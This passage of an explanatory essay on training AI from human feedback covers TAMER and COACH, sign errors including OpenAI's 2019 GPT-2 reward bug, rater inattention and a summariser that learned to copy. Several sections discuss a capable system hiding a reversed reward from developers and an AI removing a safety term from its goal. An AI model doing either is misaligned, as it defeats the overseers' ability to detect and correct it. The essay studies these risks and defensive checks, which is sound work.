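One solution is to let the praise continue after the goal. When the robot reaches the water, it reappears at the start, and the learner counts the approval that follows as part of the same total. In the corridor, a learner that always goes forward then receives 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99 this gives a discounted total of 100, compared with 25.4 for going back and forth. General generosity also stops being a problem, because adding the same amount to every signal raises every policy's total equally. In a task that ends, it raises the totals of slower policies more.

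Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success was similar for every γ below 1, and the share of fully successful robots was highest at 0.99. A new group of participants later produced similar results at that setting.

Robots with a high γ were also better at finding a new route when the best one was blocked. The researchers took robots that had learned the task well and blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way there, compared with one of the 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. A robot that looks ahead can use approval near the goal to work out a new route, whereas one with γ = 0 has learned only which step the trainer would approve of in each square.

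VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every square because there are only 30 squares. Larger tasks have too many states for this, so most algorithms mainly update the values of states near the learner's current position. Knox and Stone built a version that works this way, simulating 40-step paths from the robot's position. Even with restarts, this robot took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the original.

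Knox and Stone suspect that reward positivity was again responsible. All squares start with a value of 0, and praise raises the value of those the robot has visited. Unvisited squares stay at 0, so the robot tends to turn back towards familiar ones. The trainer can't correct this by praising the squares near the goal, because the robot never gets there. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but the robot would then spend much of its time going against the trainer's feedback. For practical use, they recommend a low γ until someone solves this problem.

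They also tried a grid with a pit that sent the robot back to the start. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, the robot with local updates did better than the one that recalculated everything. They attribute this to the weaker planner being less likely to find the positive circuits. An algorithm that is better at maximising reward can therefore do worse at the task if the reward is wrong.

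### What does silence mean?

Trainers don't respond to every action, and the learner has to interpret the silence. VI-TAMER treated silence as a reward of 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015) that its meaning depends on the trainer. Some dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and hardly ever punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If the trainer only scolds, the dog can infer from silence that it did nothing wrong.

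They counted how people behaved in 227 sessions from two online studies, in which participants taught a simple behaviour to a virtual agent:

| Strategy | Correct actions | Incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually criticism | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually criticism | 6 |
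| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

"Usually" here means more than half of the time, so in 55% of the sessions silence mostly indicated a mistake. Silence after mistakes also makes positive circuits more rewarding. If the trainer in the corridor stayed silent at each step back instead of giving −0.5, going back and forth at γ = 0.99 would be worth about 50, twice as much as before.

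Loftin and colleagues turned these strategies into a probability model. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action they consider correct, and stays silent with probability μ⁻ after one they consider incorrect. The chance of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action is correct, and

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it is incorrect.

A reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 stays silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. If the learner started with even odds, one silence would lower the probability that its action was correct to 18%. With a punishment-focused trainer, whose μ⁺ and μ⁻ are swapped, silence would raise it to 82%. With a balanced trainer, who is equally likely to stay silent after correct and incorrect actions, it would remain at 50%. Advise, the algorithm from Griffith and colleagues, ignores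 silence, which is correct only for the balanced trainer.

The learner can estimate the trainer's strategy during training. Once it is fairly sure which action is right in some situations, it can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after that action and after the others. Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on the model, SABL and I-SABL, and I-SABL estimates the strategy this way. In their online studies, the algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. The model assumes that the trainer is watching and chooses to be silent, so a trainer who has stopped paying attention could mislead the learner.

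### Praise that depends on what the learner did before

A parent may cheer when a toddler eats with a spoon and drops most of the food, but would respond differently to a ten-year-old who did the same. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge machines this way too. They asked Mechanical Turk participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, which the researchers coded as −50 to 50.

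The dog didn't actually learn anything. In the first two rounds, depending on the group, it walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), avoided them by a detour ("alright") or took the best permitted route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers compared ratings of its first step in that round:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
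| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People therefore tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. An algorithm designed for a fixed rating per action would treat much of this difference as noise, although both ratings may be sensible responses to what the trainer has seen.

The same idea may explain why trainers in some earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on. Once the learner regularly does the right thing, there is no improvement left to praise. But trainers also get tired, which would produce the same decline. In the cake-baking study, however, the number of signals per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said this was because they had begun to see that their feedback was helping.

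### COACH reads feedback as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, for trainers who judge each action against the learner's current behaviour. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is again the value of action a, and V(s) is the value of following the current policy from the start. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the learner normally does.

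Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always walks through the green squares, but −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. Praise also fades as the dog improves. If the dog takes the best route half the time and the detour otherwise, its average is 8 and the best route has an advantage of +2. When it takes the best route 90% of the time, the advantage falls to +0.4.

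The experiment only partly supports this account. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again has neither improved nor got worse, so the advantage is 0, but people gave it −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing the detour with the route they wanted, or lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback.

COACH uses each signal, f, to adjust the policy directly:

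Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).

The policy's adjustable numbers are θ, and α sets how much they change. The gradient ∇π(s, a) points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) prevents common actions from having more influence just because the learner tries them more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

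The proof still holds if the trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a given state. The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so pushing all of them up equally has no effect on average. Uniformly generous feedback therefore doesn't bias what COACH learns, but giving a wrong action more extra praise than the others does.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler lessons, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder.

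The researchers traced some of TAMER's trouble to a case in which praise made the robot stop doing the right thing. They had taught it to stay still near the ball with many rapid presses, which TAMER added up into a large reward. Later they praised it for staying still with a single press, and it drove off. This happened because TAMER learns to predict the size of the signal. If its predictions were 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward, a new signal of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, and the robot would move once that prediction fell below 3. The trainer had pressed the right button, but the praise had the effect of disapproval. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

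The comparison favours COACH in other ways, though. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used methods that COACH was designed for. COACH also had a signal that could reward a long series of earlier actions. Because TAMER had no equivalent, the researchers expected it to fail one of the five tasks.

### Feedback as communication

In the children's game of hot and cold, one player calls out "warmer" as the other gets closer to a hidden object. The searcher understands "warmer" as information about where to go, and doesn't step back just to hear it again. The caller relies on this. On this view, the trainers who created positive circuits were teaching sensibly, and the algorithm was wrong to treat their feedback as reward to maximise.

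Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a virtual animal-training task to compare two accounts of what teachers expect. In the first, teachers expect the learner to maximise its total reward, so they should avoid giving a net positive reward for any loop of actions. In the second, they expect the learner to treat each signal as a comment on an action, so they can praise every good step without worrying about the total. Participants rated isolated actions in one experiment and taught a learner over time in another. Both experiments supported the second account. Ho, Cushman and colleagues favour the same account in a later article, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

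People seem to think about punishing each other in a similar way. *Punishment*, a paper with two experiments, reports that people expect a punishment that causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that causes a loss, provided it gets a message across. A punishment without a loss would have no effect on someone who responded only to losses.

This is a good argument against adding up praise, but it doesn't settle what each signal means. TAMER interprets "good" as approval of the action, COACH interprets it as a sign that the action is better than usual, and many of the people who taught Sophie used it to mean "do this next". These interpretations can lead to different behaviour. When a bad dog takes the detour and gets a treat, TAMER learns to predict approval for the detour in general, whereas COACH only makes the detour more likely for now, and the trainer can still criticise it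 later.

Treating approval as reward is not always a mistake. The robots that found a new route to the water did so by maximising total future approval, in a task where praise continued after they reached the goal. A learner that treated each signal only as a comment on one step would have had no guidance on where to go when the path was blocked.

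## What happens when the sign of the feedback is wrong?

A sign error can reverse a single piece of feedback, all the feedback from a rater who has misread the scale, or, if a programmer leaves out a minus sign, the feedback from every rater. Scattered errors mostly slow learning, but when feedback is consistently reversed, the model learns the wrong behaviour as efficiently as it would have learned the right one from correct feedback.

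### Random flips

Suppose approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and each signal flips with probability ε. If the trainer means z, the learner receives z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε. The average signal is

(1 − ε)z − εz = (1 − 2ε)z.

If feedback has the wrong sign with probability ε = 0.3, an action that deserves +1 gets 0.4 on average. At ε = 0.5 the average is zero, and above that it is negative, so good actions receive more disapproval than approval.

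If ε is below 0.5 and the same for every action, flips shrink all the averages by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. The best action therefore keeps the highest average, but the learner needs more feedback to find it. An average of n signals typically has an error of up to about 1/√n, so keeping the error equally small relative to the shrunken averages requires n to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate ε | Average signal for a good action | Growth in signals needed, 1/(1 − 2ε)² | Signals for a majority that is right 99% of the time |
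|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | about 130 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

In the third column, signals also vary for other reasons, such as the trainer's mood, so the learner needs several of them even without flips. In the last column, the trainer's only fault is the random flips.

Unequal flip rates can slow the learner down and can also make it prefer the worse action. Suppose a trainer approves of action A 90% of the time and of B 70% of the time. With approval scored as +1 and disapproval as −1, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4. If 30% of the signals for A flip but only 5% of those for B, the averages become 0.32 and 0.36, so B now has the higher average.

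### Wrong feedback in simulation

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) tested random sign flips on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot sorted plain and patterned objects onto opposite sides of a table. In the other, it navigated a maze to a goal up to 24 steps away. A program acted as the teacher, giving +1 to each action that matched its preferred solution and −1 to every other action. This feedback directly raised or lowered the robot's tendency to repeat the action. Some robots also received a task reward, which adjusted the same tendencies.

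The researchers ran 1,000 training sessions for each setting. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of the successful sessions to learn the task.

| Flip rate | Sorting, feedback only | Sorting, feedback and task reward | Maze, feedback only | Maze, feedback and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 503 | 503 | 393 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 892 | 859 | 871 | 729 |
| 0.3 | 4,065 | 4,184 | 5,681 | 5,163 |
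| 0.5 | never learned | never learned | never learned | never learned |

The results fit the arithmetic fairly well. When the flip rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the formula predicts that the learner will need four times as many signals, and the majority counts rise about sixfold. With feedback only, the robots needed 4.6 times as many steps for sorting and 6.5 times as many for the maze. Learning failed at 0.5, as expected. The experiment did not test higher rates, at which the robots might learn the opposite behaviour.

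The task reward did surprisingly little to offset random feedback. Robots with no teacher learned the maze from the task reward alone within about 25,000 steps, but none learned it when the researchers added a teacher whose comments were right half the time.

Najar and colleagues observe that feedback has a much stronger effect than task reward in their system, and that the effect of the reward fades as the robot learns to predict it. With their settings, a robot that knows the maze loses about 0.03 points of discounted task reward if it steps backwards when it is twenty steps from the goal. Each piece of feedback counts for plus or minus one point, and this never fades. Knox and Stone's methods avoid the problem by gradually reducing the weight of the trainer's approval.

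The task reward made up for missing feedback much better than for wrong feedback. When the teacher commented on only half of the possible actions, but always correctly, every robot with a task reward learned the maze, while none learned it from feedback alone.

Adding correct instructions from the teacher, such as a gesture for "go left", helped even more, though the robot had to work out what each one meant. At a flip rate of 0.3, this cut the steps needed in the maze from 5,681 to 135. The same gesture applied in many parts of the maze, so the robot could pool feedback from all of them, and the random errors cancelled out sooner. At a flip rate of 0.5, however, 997 of the 1,000 sessions still failed.

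### A rater who reverses everything

Najar and colleagues also trained a physical robot, using a nod for approval and a shake of the head for disapproval. In Bulgaria, people traditionally nod for "no" and shake their heads for "yes", so a teacher who followed this custom would reverse the sign of every signal.

For this teacher ε is 1 and the average signal is −z, which is as strong and noise-free as perfect feedback. The robot therefore learns the wrong behavior quickly, and more feedback from the same person reinforces it. Anyone who discovers the reversal can recover perfect feedback by multiplying the signals by −1, but the information lost at ε = 0.5 is gone for good. The arithmetic is the same whether the person misunderstood the scale or reversed the signals on purpose.

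A reversed rater does less harm when other raters judge the same material. If one rater in ten is reversed and all ten judge everything, the average signal falls to 0.8 of its error-free value, as it would if 10% of labels were flipped at random. But if the reversed rater is the only one who reads French, a language model may learn to be polite in English but rude in French. The overall flip rate could be 10% in both cases, so you couldn't tell them apart from that rate alone.

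The effect of reversed feedback also depends on how detailed the feedback is. In the maze, the teacher only distinguished right from wrong. If someone reversed those comments, the robot would learn to avoid the correct direction but would have no reason to prefer any particular wrong one. If a teacher instead gives −1 for a detour and −5 for driving into a fire, reversal turns these scores into +1 and +5, and the robot learns to prefer the fire. A reward model also gives graded scores, so reversing them gives the highest reward to the text it had rated worst.

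### OpenAI's sign error

The feedback had the wrong sign during experiments at OpenAI that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way, and they asked labellers to choose the most positive and happy of four continuations. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its mood was positive.

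A member of the team then reorganised some of the code, a routine change that shouldn't affect how a program behaves. The change introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which normally penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. GPT-2 was now learning to write what labellers liked least. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing an innocent passage. The text was still fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

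OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), calls the result "maximally bad output". Both accounts suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented it by letting labellers stop the training when they saw what the model was writing.

The labellers could have followed the instructions perfectly and agreed with each other every time, and the model would still have learned the opposite of what they wanted. Because the sign was reversed, more careful labelling would have trained the model more accurately towards the outputs they disliked.

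*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (Jai and Writer, 2024), a script for an educational video, suggests that the labellers unknowingly made things worse during the run. The more they objected to explicit text, the lower the reward model scored it, and the more the reversed training favoured it. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its procedure makes it plausible. In some experiments, labellers judged new output throughout training, during which the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Some comparisons included two continuations from the starting model and two from the model in training. Labellers would therefore have kept choosing ordinary text over explicit text, and the team could add those choices to the reward model's training data.

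### Why the text stayed fluent

OpenAI's description is puzzling at first. Correct training maximises E[r] − β·KL, the average score minus the penalty. If both signs flip, it maximises

−E[r] + β·KL,

which rewards the model for low scores and also for abandoning normal language. That should produce gibberish. Suppose the starting model would produce a particular string of random word fragments with probability 10^−100, and the string has a score of 0. With β = 1, a model that always wrote this string would gain 230 points from the reversed penalty, because the natural logarithm of 10^100 is about 230. A model that always wrote an explicit continuation with a starting probability of 0.01 and a score of −5 would get only 9.6 points, 5 from the score and 4.6 from the penalty.

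The penalty must therefore have ended up with its normal sign. As Jai and Writer point out, OpenAI has never revealed the exact details of the bug, so any explanation of how this happened is a reconstruction. In the published method, the penalty is part of the reward for each answer:

R = r − β·log(π/ρ).

Suppose the bug changed the minus sign in this formula to a plus, and also reversed R as a whole. The result would be

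−(r + β·log(π/ρ)) = −r − β·log(π/ρ).

This reverses the penalty twice, which restores it, but reverses the score only once. Jai and Writer propose the same explanation and suggest that deleting one minus sign could have been enough if the program used the affected code in both places.

With the score reversed and the penalty intact, the optimal policy changes from π ∝ ρ·exp(r/β) to

π ∝ ρ·exp(−r/β).

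Here is an invented example with three possible continuations and β = 1:

| Continuation | Starting probability | Score | Probability after correct training | Probability after reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 60% | +1 | 81% | 11% |
| Neutral | 39% | 0 | 19% | 19% |
| Explicit | 1% | −5 | about 0% | 71% |

For the last column, the three weights are 0.60·e^(−1) = 0.22, 0.39 and 0.01·e^5 = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.09, gives the probabilities. The explicit continuation starts out rare, but its score is so low that it dominates after the reversal. Its probability would be 99.8% at β = 0.5 but only 14% at β = 2. Gibberish with a starting probability of 10^−100 and a score of 0 would remain negligible at any of these settings.

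The penalty limits how unlikely the model's output can be under the starting model, whatever its content. For their final experiments with cheerful text, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to keep the KL divergence at about 10. A divergence of 10 lets a model always write a kind of text that the starting model would produce only once in about 22,000 (e^10) attempts. If the faulty run had a similar setting, GPT-2 could write only explicit text and still sound natural. In that run, the penalty kept the model's English fluent, which made the output more offensive.

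The incident shows that a reversed reward can persist to the end of a training run at a leading laboratory. It is weaker evidence of what usually happens, because Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward would normally produce incoherent text. The fault was also easy to see once someone looked at the output. What counted as "maximally bad" depended on what the labellers had learned to reject. Without the instruction about explicit content, the model might well have written gloomy stories instead.

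The same paper's formula for the reward model's loss is missing a minus sign. Minimising the loss as printed would teach the reward model to give the labellers' favourite texts the lowest scores. The correctly trained models did learn to write cheerful text, so the mistake was evidently in the paper and not in the code.

### Could a sign error in a more capable system be catastrophic?

Yudkowsky raised this possibility in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), two years before OpenAI's report. If engineers could write down everything that humans value as a formula, V, and built an extremely capable AI to maximise it, a single wrong sign would make the AI maximise −V instead. While an AI indifferent to people might kill everyone in pursuit of some other goal, one that maximised −V would seek whatever people consider worst, which might mean keeping them alive to suffer. Yudkowsky calls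 an outcome worse than everyone's quick death a hyperexistential catastrophe, and argues that designers should stay far away from any design that could lead to one.

The GPT-2 incident made the idea seem less far-fetched to some readers. In a 2020 forum discussion, a user called Anirandis asked how likely such a bug would be in a much more powerful system, and took the fact that the researchers had been asleep as evidence that OpenAI could have been more careful.

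One reply is that developers would notice a reversed reward and fix the system or switch it off. A chess program trained this way, for example, would lose its games. A reversed system could get through training only by hiding the fault, and to do that it would already have to be capable enough to understand its situation. Anirandis had asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, about this and thought Shah was probably right that a reversal would be unlikely to survive training unless the system hid it.

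Simple tests would also help. Before training begins, a developer can give the program one good answer and one terrible one, and check which gets the higher reward. During training, the developer can read samples or set the run to stop automatically if the results get worse. When OpenAI's labellers compared new output with the starting model's during a run, OpenAI could already see how often they preferred the new output. In a reversed run, this figure should have fallen towards zero, so a rule to stop training when it dropped well below half would probably have caught the bug.

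These are good reasons to think that a reversal would usually be caught early. But the argument about capability is weaker for language models than for a chess program that starts from nothing. GPT-2 could already write when the faulty training began, and the reversed reward redirected that ability. A much more capable model might already understand that it was being tested. To avoid being caught, though, it would have to start hiding the change before anyone read its output, which GPT-2 did not do.

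Tests before release can't catch an error that someone introduces afterwards, and Anirandis came to see this as the more serious risk. The discussion included the writer Gwern's example of a programmer who changes the meaning of a yes-or-no entry in a database but forgets to update the programs that use it. If an AI system is still learning from that database, it may start to minimise what it used to maximise. Protecting against this requires checks that continue for as long as the system is learning.

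Other proposals would make a reversal less harmful if it did happen. The version of Yudkowsky's article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, considers adding a second term, W, to the AI's goal:

U = V + W.

W would count something pointless, such as a piece of paper with a certain code on it, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe in such papers. People would still die, but the AI would have no reason to make them suffer. The article rejects this simple version because an AI that could redesign itself would have a reason to remove W, since the papers are a threat only because W counts them as terrible.

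Anirandis points out a second weakness. If only V changes sign, the AI will pursue −V and still avoid the papers. The GPT-2 bug seems to have been a partial reversal of this kind, since the score changed sign while the penalty did not.

A proposal that Anirandis attributes to Stuart Armstrong uses multiplication instead. It scales U to lie between 0 and 1 and has the AI maximise X·U, where X is a trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1. If the best achievable world has U = 0.9, the AI chooses that world and sets X to 1, for a total of 0.9. If a bug makes it minimise X·U, it chooses the same world and sets X to −1, for a total of −0.9. This wouldn't help if the system had learned U from reversed labels, because the best world might then have a U of 0.1 and the worst 0.9.

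Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to avoid giving early systems a complete description of human values, especially of outcomes worse than death. Labellers could mark death and all worse outcomes simply as "bad", so that a reversed system couldn't single out the worst. The equivalent in OpenAI's experiment would have been to leave explicit text out of the instructions, but it was mentioned there to stop a correctly trained model from writing it. A reader commenting on the Arbital article similarly objected that it is hard to learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid.

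## What happens when the rater is not paying attention?

Unlike a rater who reads the scale backwards, an inattentive rater hasn't looked at the behaviour. Missing or random feedback mostly slows the learner down, but late feedback and ratings based on shortcuts can teach it the wrong thing.

### Missing answers, guesses and shortcuts

If a trainer responds to only a quarter of the learner's actions, and those actions are a fair sample, the learner needs about four times as many actions to collect the same amount of feedback. But the missing feedback may be concentrated in certain situations. For example, a trainer who stops paying attention after the start of each Tetris game gives no feedback on tall stacks, where a mistake can end the game.

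Gaps in feedback also cause errors in an algorithm that interprets silence, as the one from Loftin and colleagues does. When a trainer who usually praises good actions leaves the room, the algorithm takes the silence after each correct action as a sign that the action was wrong.

A rater who guesses between two answers picks the better one half the time, so guessing on 30% of comparisons has the same effect as flipping 15% of the labels. If careful raters would choose A over B 90% of the time, this guessing lowers A's share to 78% and the fitted reward gap from 2.2 points to about 1.3, which still leaves A ahead. But if raters guess mainly when the answers are long, the reward model learns less about long answers than about short ones.

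A labeller who relies on a shortcut can look more reliable than one who sometimes guesses. Someone who always picks the answer with more references might agree with a careful reader 85% of the time, while someone who guesses on 40% of comparisons and reads the rest carefully agrees 80% of the time. But the guesser's mistakes are random, whereas the shortcut teaches the model to add references. The model can then produce more and more answers that the shortcut misjudges.

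### Late signals and the wrong action

When TAMER spreads a trainer's signal over several recent actions, it uses a delay distribution, which gives the probability of each possible reaction time. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

c = ∫ f(d) dd, taken from d₁ to d₂,

where f is the delay distribution and the action took place between d₁ and d₂ seconds before the press.

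For example, suppose that reaction times are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds and a robot chooses a new action every 0.3 seconds. The trainer presses "good" 0.1 seconds into the current action:

| Action | Time before the press | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | 0 to 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| One action earlier | 0.1 to 0.4 seconds | 1/3 |
| Two actions earlier | 0.4 to 0.7 seconds | 1/2 |
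| Three actions earlier | 0.7 to 1.0 seconds | 1/6 |

TAMER adjusts its prediction for each action in proportion to that action's share of the credit for the feedback. The learner needs many presses to work out which action the trainer liked, and the actions around the good one have to vary. If the robot always turns left and then brakes, the learner has trouble telling which action earned the praise.

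The method fails when the trainer responds later than the assumed distribution of delays allows. If someone looks up from their phone and praises a turn that the robot made two seconds ago, the credit goes instead to whatever the robot has done since, such as bumping into a chair. A designer could allow for delays between 0.2 and 3.2 seconds, but then no single action would get more than a tenth of the credit, and the robot would learn more slowly even from attentive trainers.

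Slower tasks avoid much of this problem. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, used a version of Tetris in a 2013 experiment. The learner made one decision per piece, and the program gave all the credit to the latest decision. Trainers could slow the pieces down or pause the game. Paid labellers don't have this problem, because each click applies to the answers on the screen.

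### Robots that notice when nobody is watching

With a physical robot, an absent trainer also can't stop an accident. Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) give the example of a robot that puts away cups, which may leave broken glass all over the kitchen if it experiments while nobody is there. With their algorithm, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), the robot tries new actions only while a person is paying attention. Otherwise it keeps to a method that already seems reliable, even if a better one may exist. AMPS builds on the policy-shaping approach of Griffith and colleagues, which treats feedback as evidence about which action is right.

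With AMPS, the robot has to wait until the person happens to look. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) let the robot ask a busy teacher for attention. In simulation, this version received 89.9% less feedback than AMPS, yet the area under its learning curve, a measure of performance over all of training, was 11.0% larger. In a study with people and a physical robot, participants got 77.5% more of their own work done and gave 48.5% less feedback than with AMPS, and the robot performed no worse.

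These results suggest that a teacher doesn't have to watch all the time if the robot can ask for help. The comparison is with AMPS, which already adapts to the teacher's attention, so the figures don't show how either version compares with a robot that ignores attention.

### Can a learner win back the trainer's attention?

Li and colleagues tried to keep trainers interested by showing them a chart above the Tetris board. For one group, the chart showed how many lines the learner had cleared in each game. For another, it showed how uncertain the learner was about each move. A control group saw only the game. They recruited 70 people online, who could train as often as they liked for seven days, and analysed the 51 who had trained a learner under the right ID.

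The program calculated uncertainty from how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. Feedback on a board therefore reduced the uncertainty shown for similar boards, even if the feedback was wrong.

| | Control | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training, compared with control | – | 220% more | 128% more |
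| Moves during training, compared with control | – | 565% more | 274% more |
| Feedback given, compared with control | – | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts kept people training longer, although the increase in moves with the uncertainty chart fell just short of statistical significance. The group that gave the most feedback ended up with the worst players, but the differences in lines cleared were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the uncertainty chart did harm. It does show that a large increase in feedback doesn't necessarily produce a better learner.

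Li and colleagues suspect that trainers tried to improve whatever the chart measured. People who saw the uncertainty chart commented on a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, which probably taught the learner little. Those in the same group who gave more focused feedback had learners that played better. Judging by the averages, the performance group gave about 40% as much feedback per move as the control group. These trainers may have been watching closely and commenting only when it mattered, so the number of button presses is a poor measure of attention.

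In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues describe, learners deliberately made moves they expected to be worse when the trainer's feedback became sparse. Trainers responded by giving feedback more often, but these learners performed worse than ones that always chose the move they rated highest.

### A summariser that learned to copy

OpenAI's copying summariser may have learned from a labelling shortcut. The version that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Besides comparing its summaries with human-written ones, they tested a simple program that copied the first three sentences of the source:

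| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model beat human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences beat human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| First three sentences beat trained model | 55% | 60% |

After all that training, labellers liked the model's summaries slightly less than the opening sentences of the text.

The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source to measure how much copying helped accuracy. The copying model was accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The imitating model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging separate facts. Labellers were instructed to reject information that didn't appear in the text. The starting model was accurate when it happened to copy, so labellers rewarded copying and the model learned to do it more.

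Copied summaries beat clumsy paraphrases because they were more accurate. The team suspected that they also beat human-written summaries because labellers were mainly checking for copied sentences, which is much quicker than deciding whether a summary covers the important points.

Some of the human writers' losses could be due to shortened articles rather than hasty labelling. The team cut off long articles after 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person who had summarised the whole article might have included facts from the missing part, and a careful labeller who saw only the shortened text would have been right to reject them.

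### Why the quality checks missed it

OpenAI hired its labellers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers, using written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. When several trusted labellers agreed on an item, Scale used it as a test question. It mixed these questions into the work of its freelancers and removed those who did badly on them.

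Test questions can catch inattentive freelancers only if the freelancers can't recognise them. The test questions all came from the starting model, so at first they looked like the rest of the work. As training changed the model's writing, they began to stand out. A freelancer who noticed could have taken care over the test questions and rushed the rest.

The test questions may also have been too easy. Questions on which several people agree are likely to be clearer than average, so a shortcut could work well on them and fail elsewhere. If the trusted labellers used the same shortcut, using it would improve a labeller's test score. A labeller who asked a chatbot to choose would be even harder to catch. The chatbot would probably get the clear questions right, and the labels from everyone who used it would reflect its preferences.

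The researchers collected labels throughout training because a reward model that had seen only the starting model's summaries might misjudge later ones, so Scale also had to work fast. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They planned to switch to collecting labels in batches, training the reward model on each batch and then keeping it fixed while they trained the summariser. Scale would then have time to check each batch before anyone used it.

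The team's earlier rating scale was even easier to game. If most answers deserve a 7 or an 8, someone who always enters 7 looks fairly accurate without reading anything. Choosing the best of four summaries avoids this problem, but honest labellers often disagree about which is best, so a careless labeller doesn't stand out.

### When the rater has no opinion to give

A rater can read carefully and still have no opinion to report. If a chatbot answers "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", few people have a firm view on whether the reply deserves 60 points or 80. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels may be non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but respond because the task requires it. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked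 the same political question months apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report 19.9% of 683 pairs in the main analysis but 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. The two PRISM figures are too far apart for either to be a reliable estimate.

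They then examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". Another 14 were preferences that people seemed to have formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion or careless reading and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

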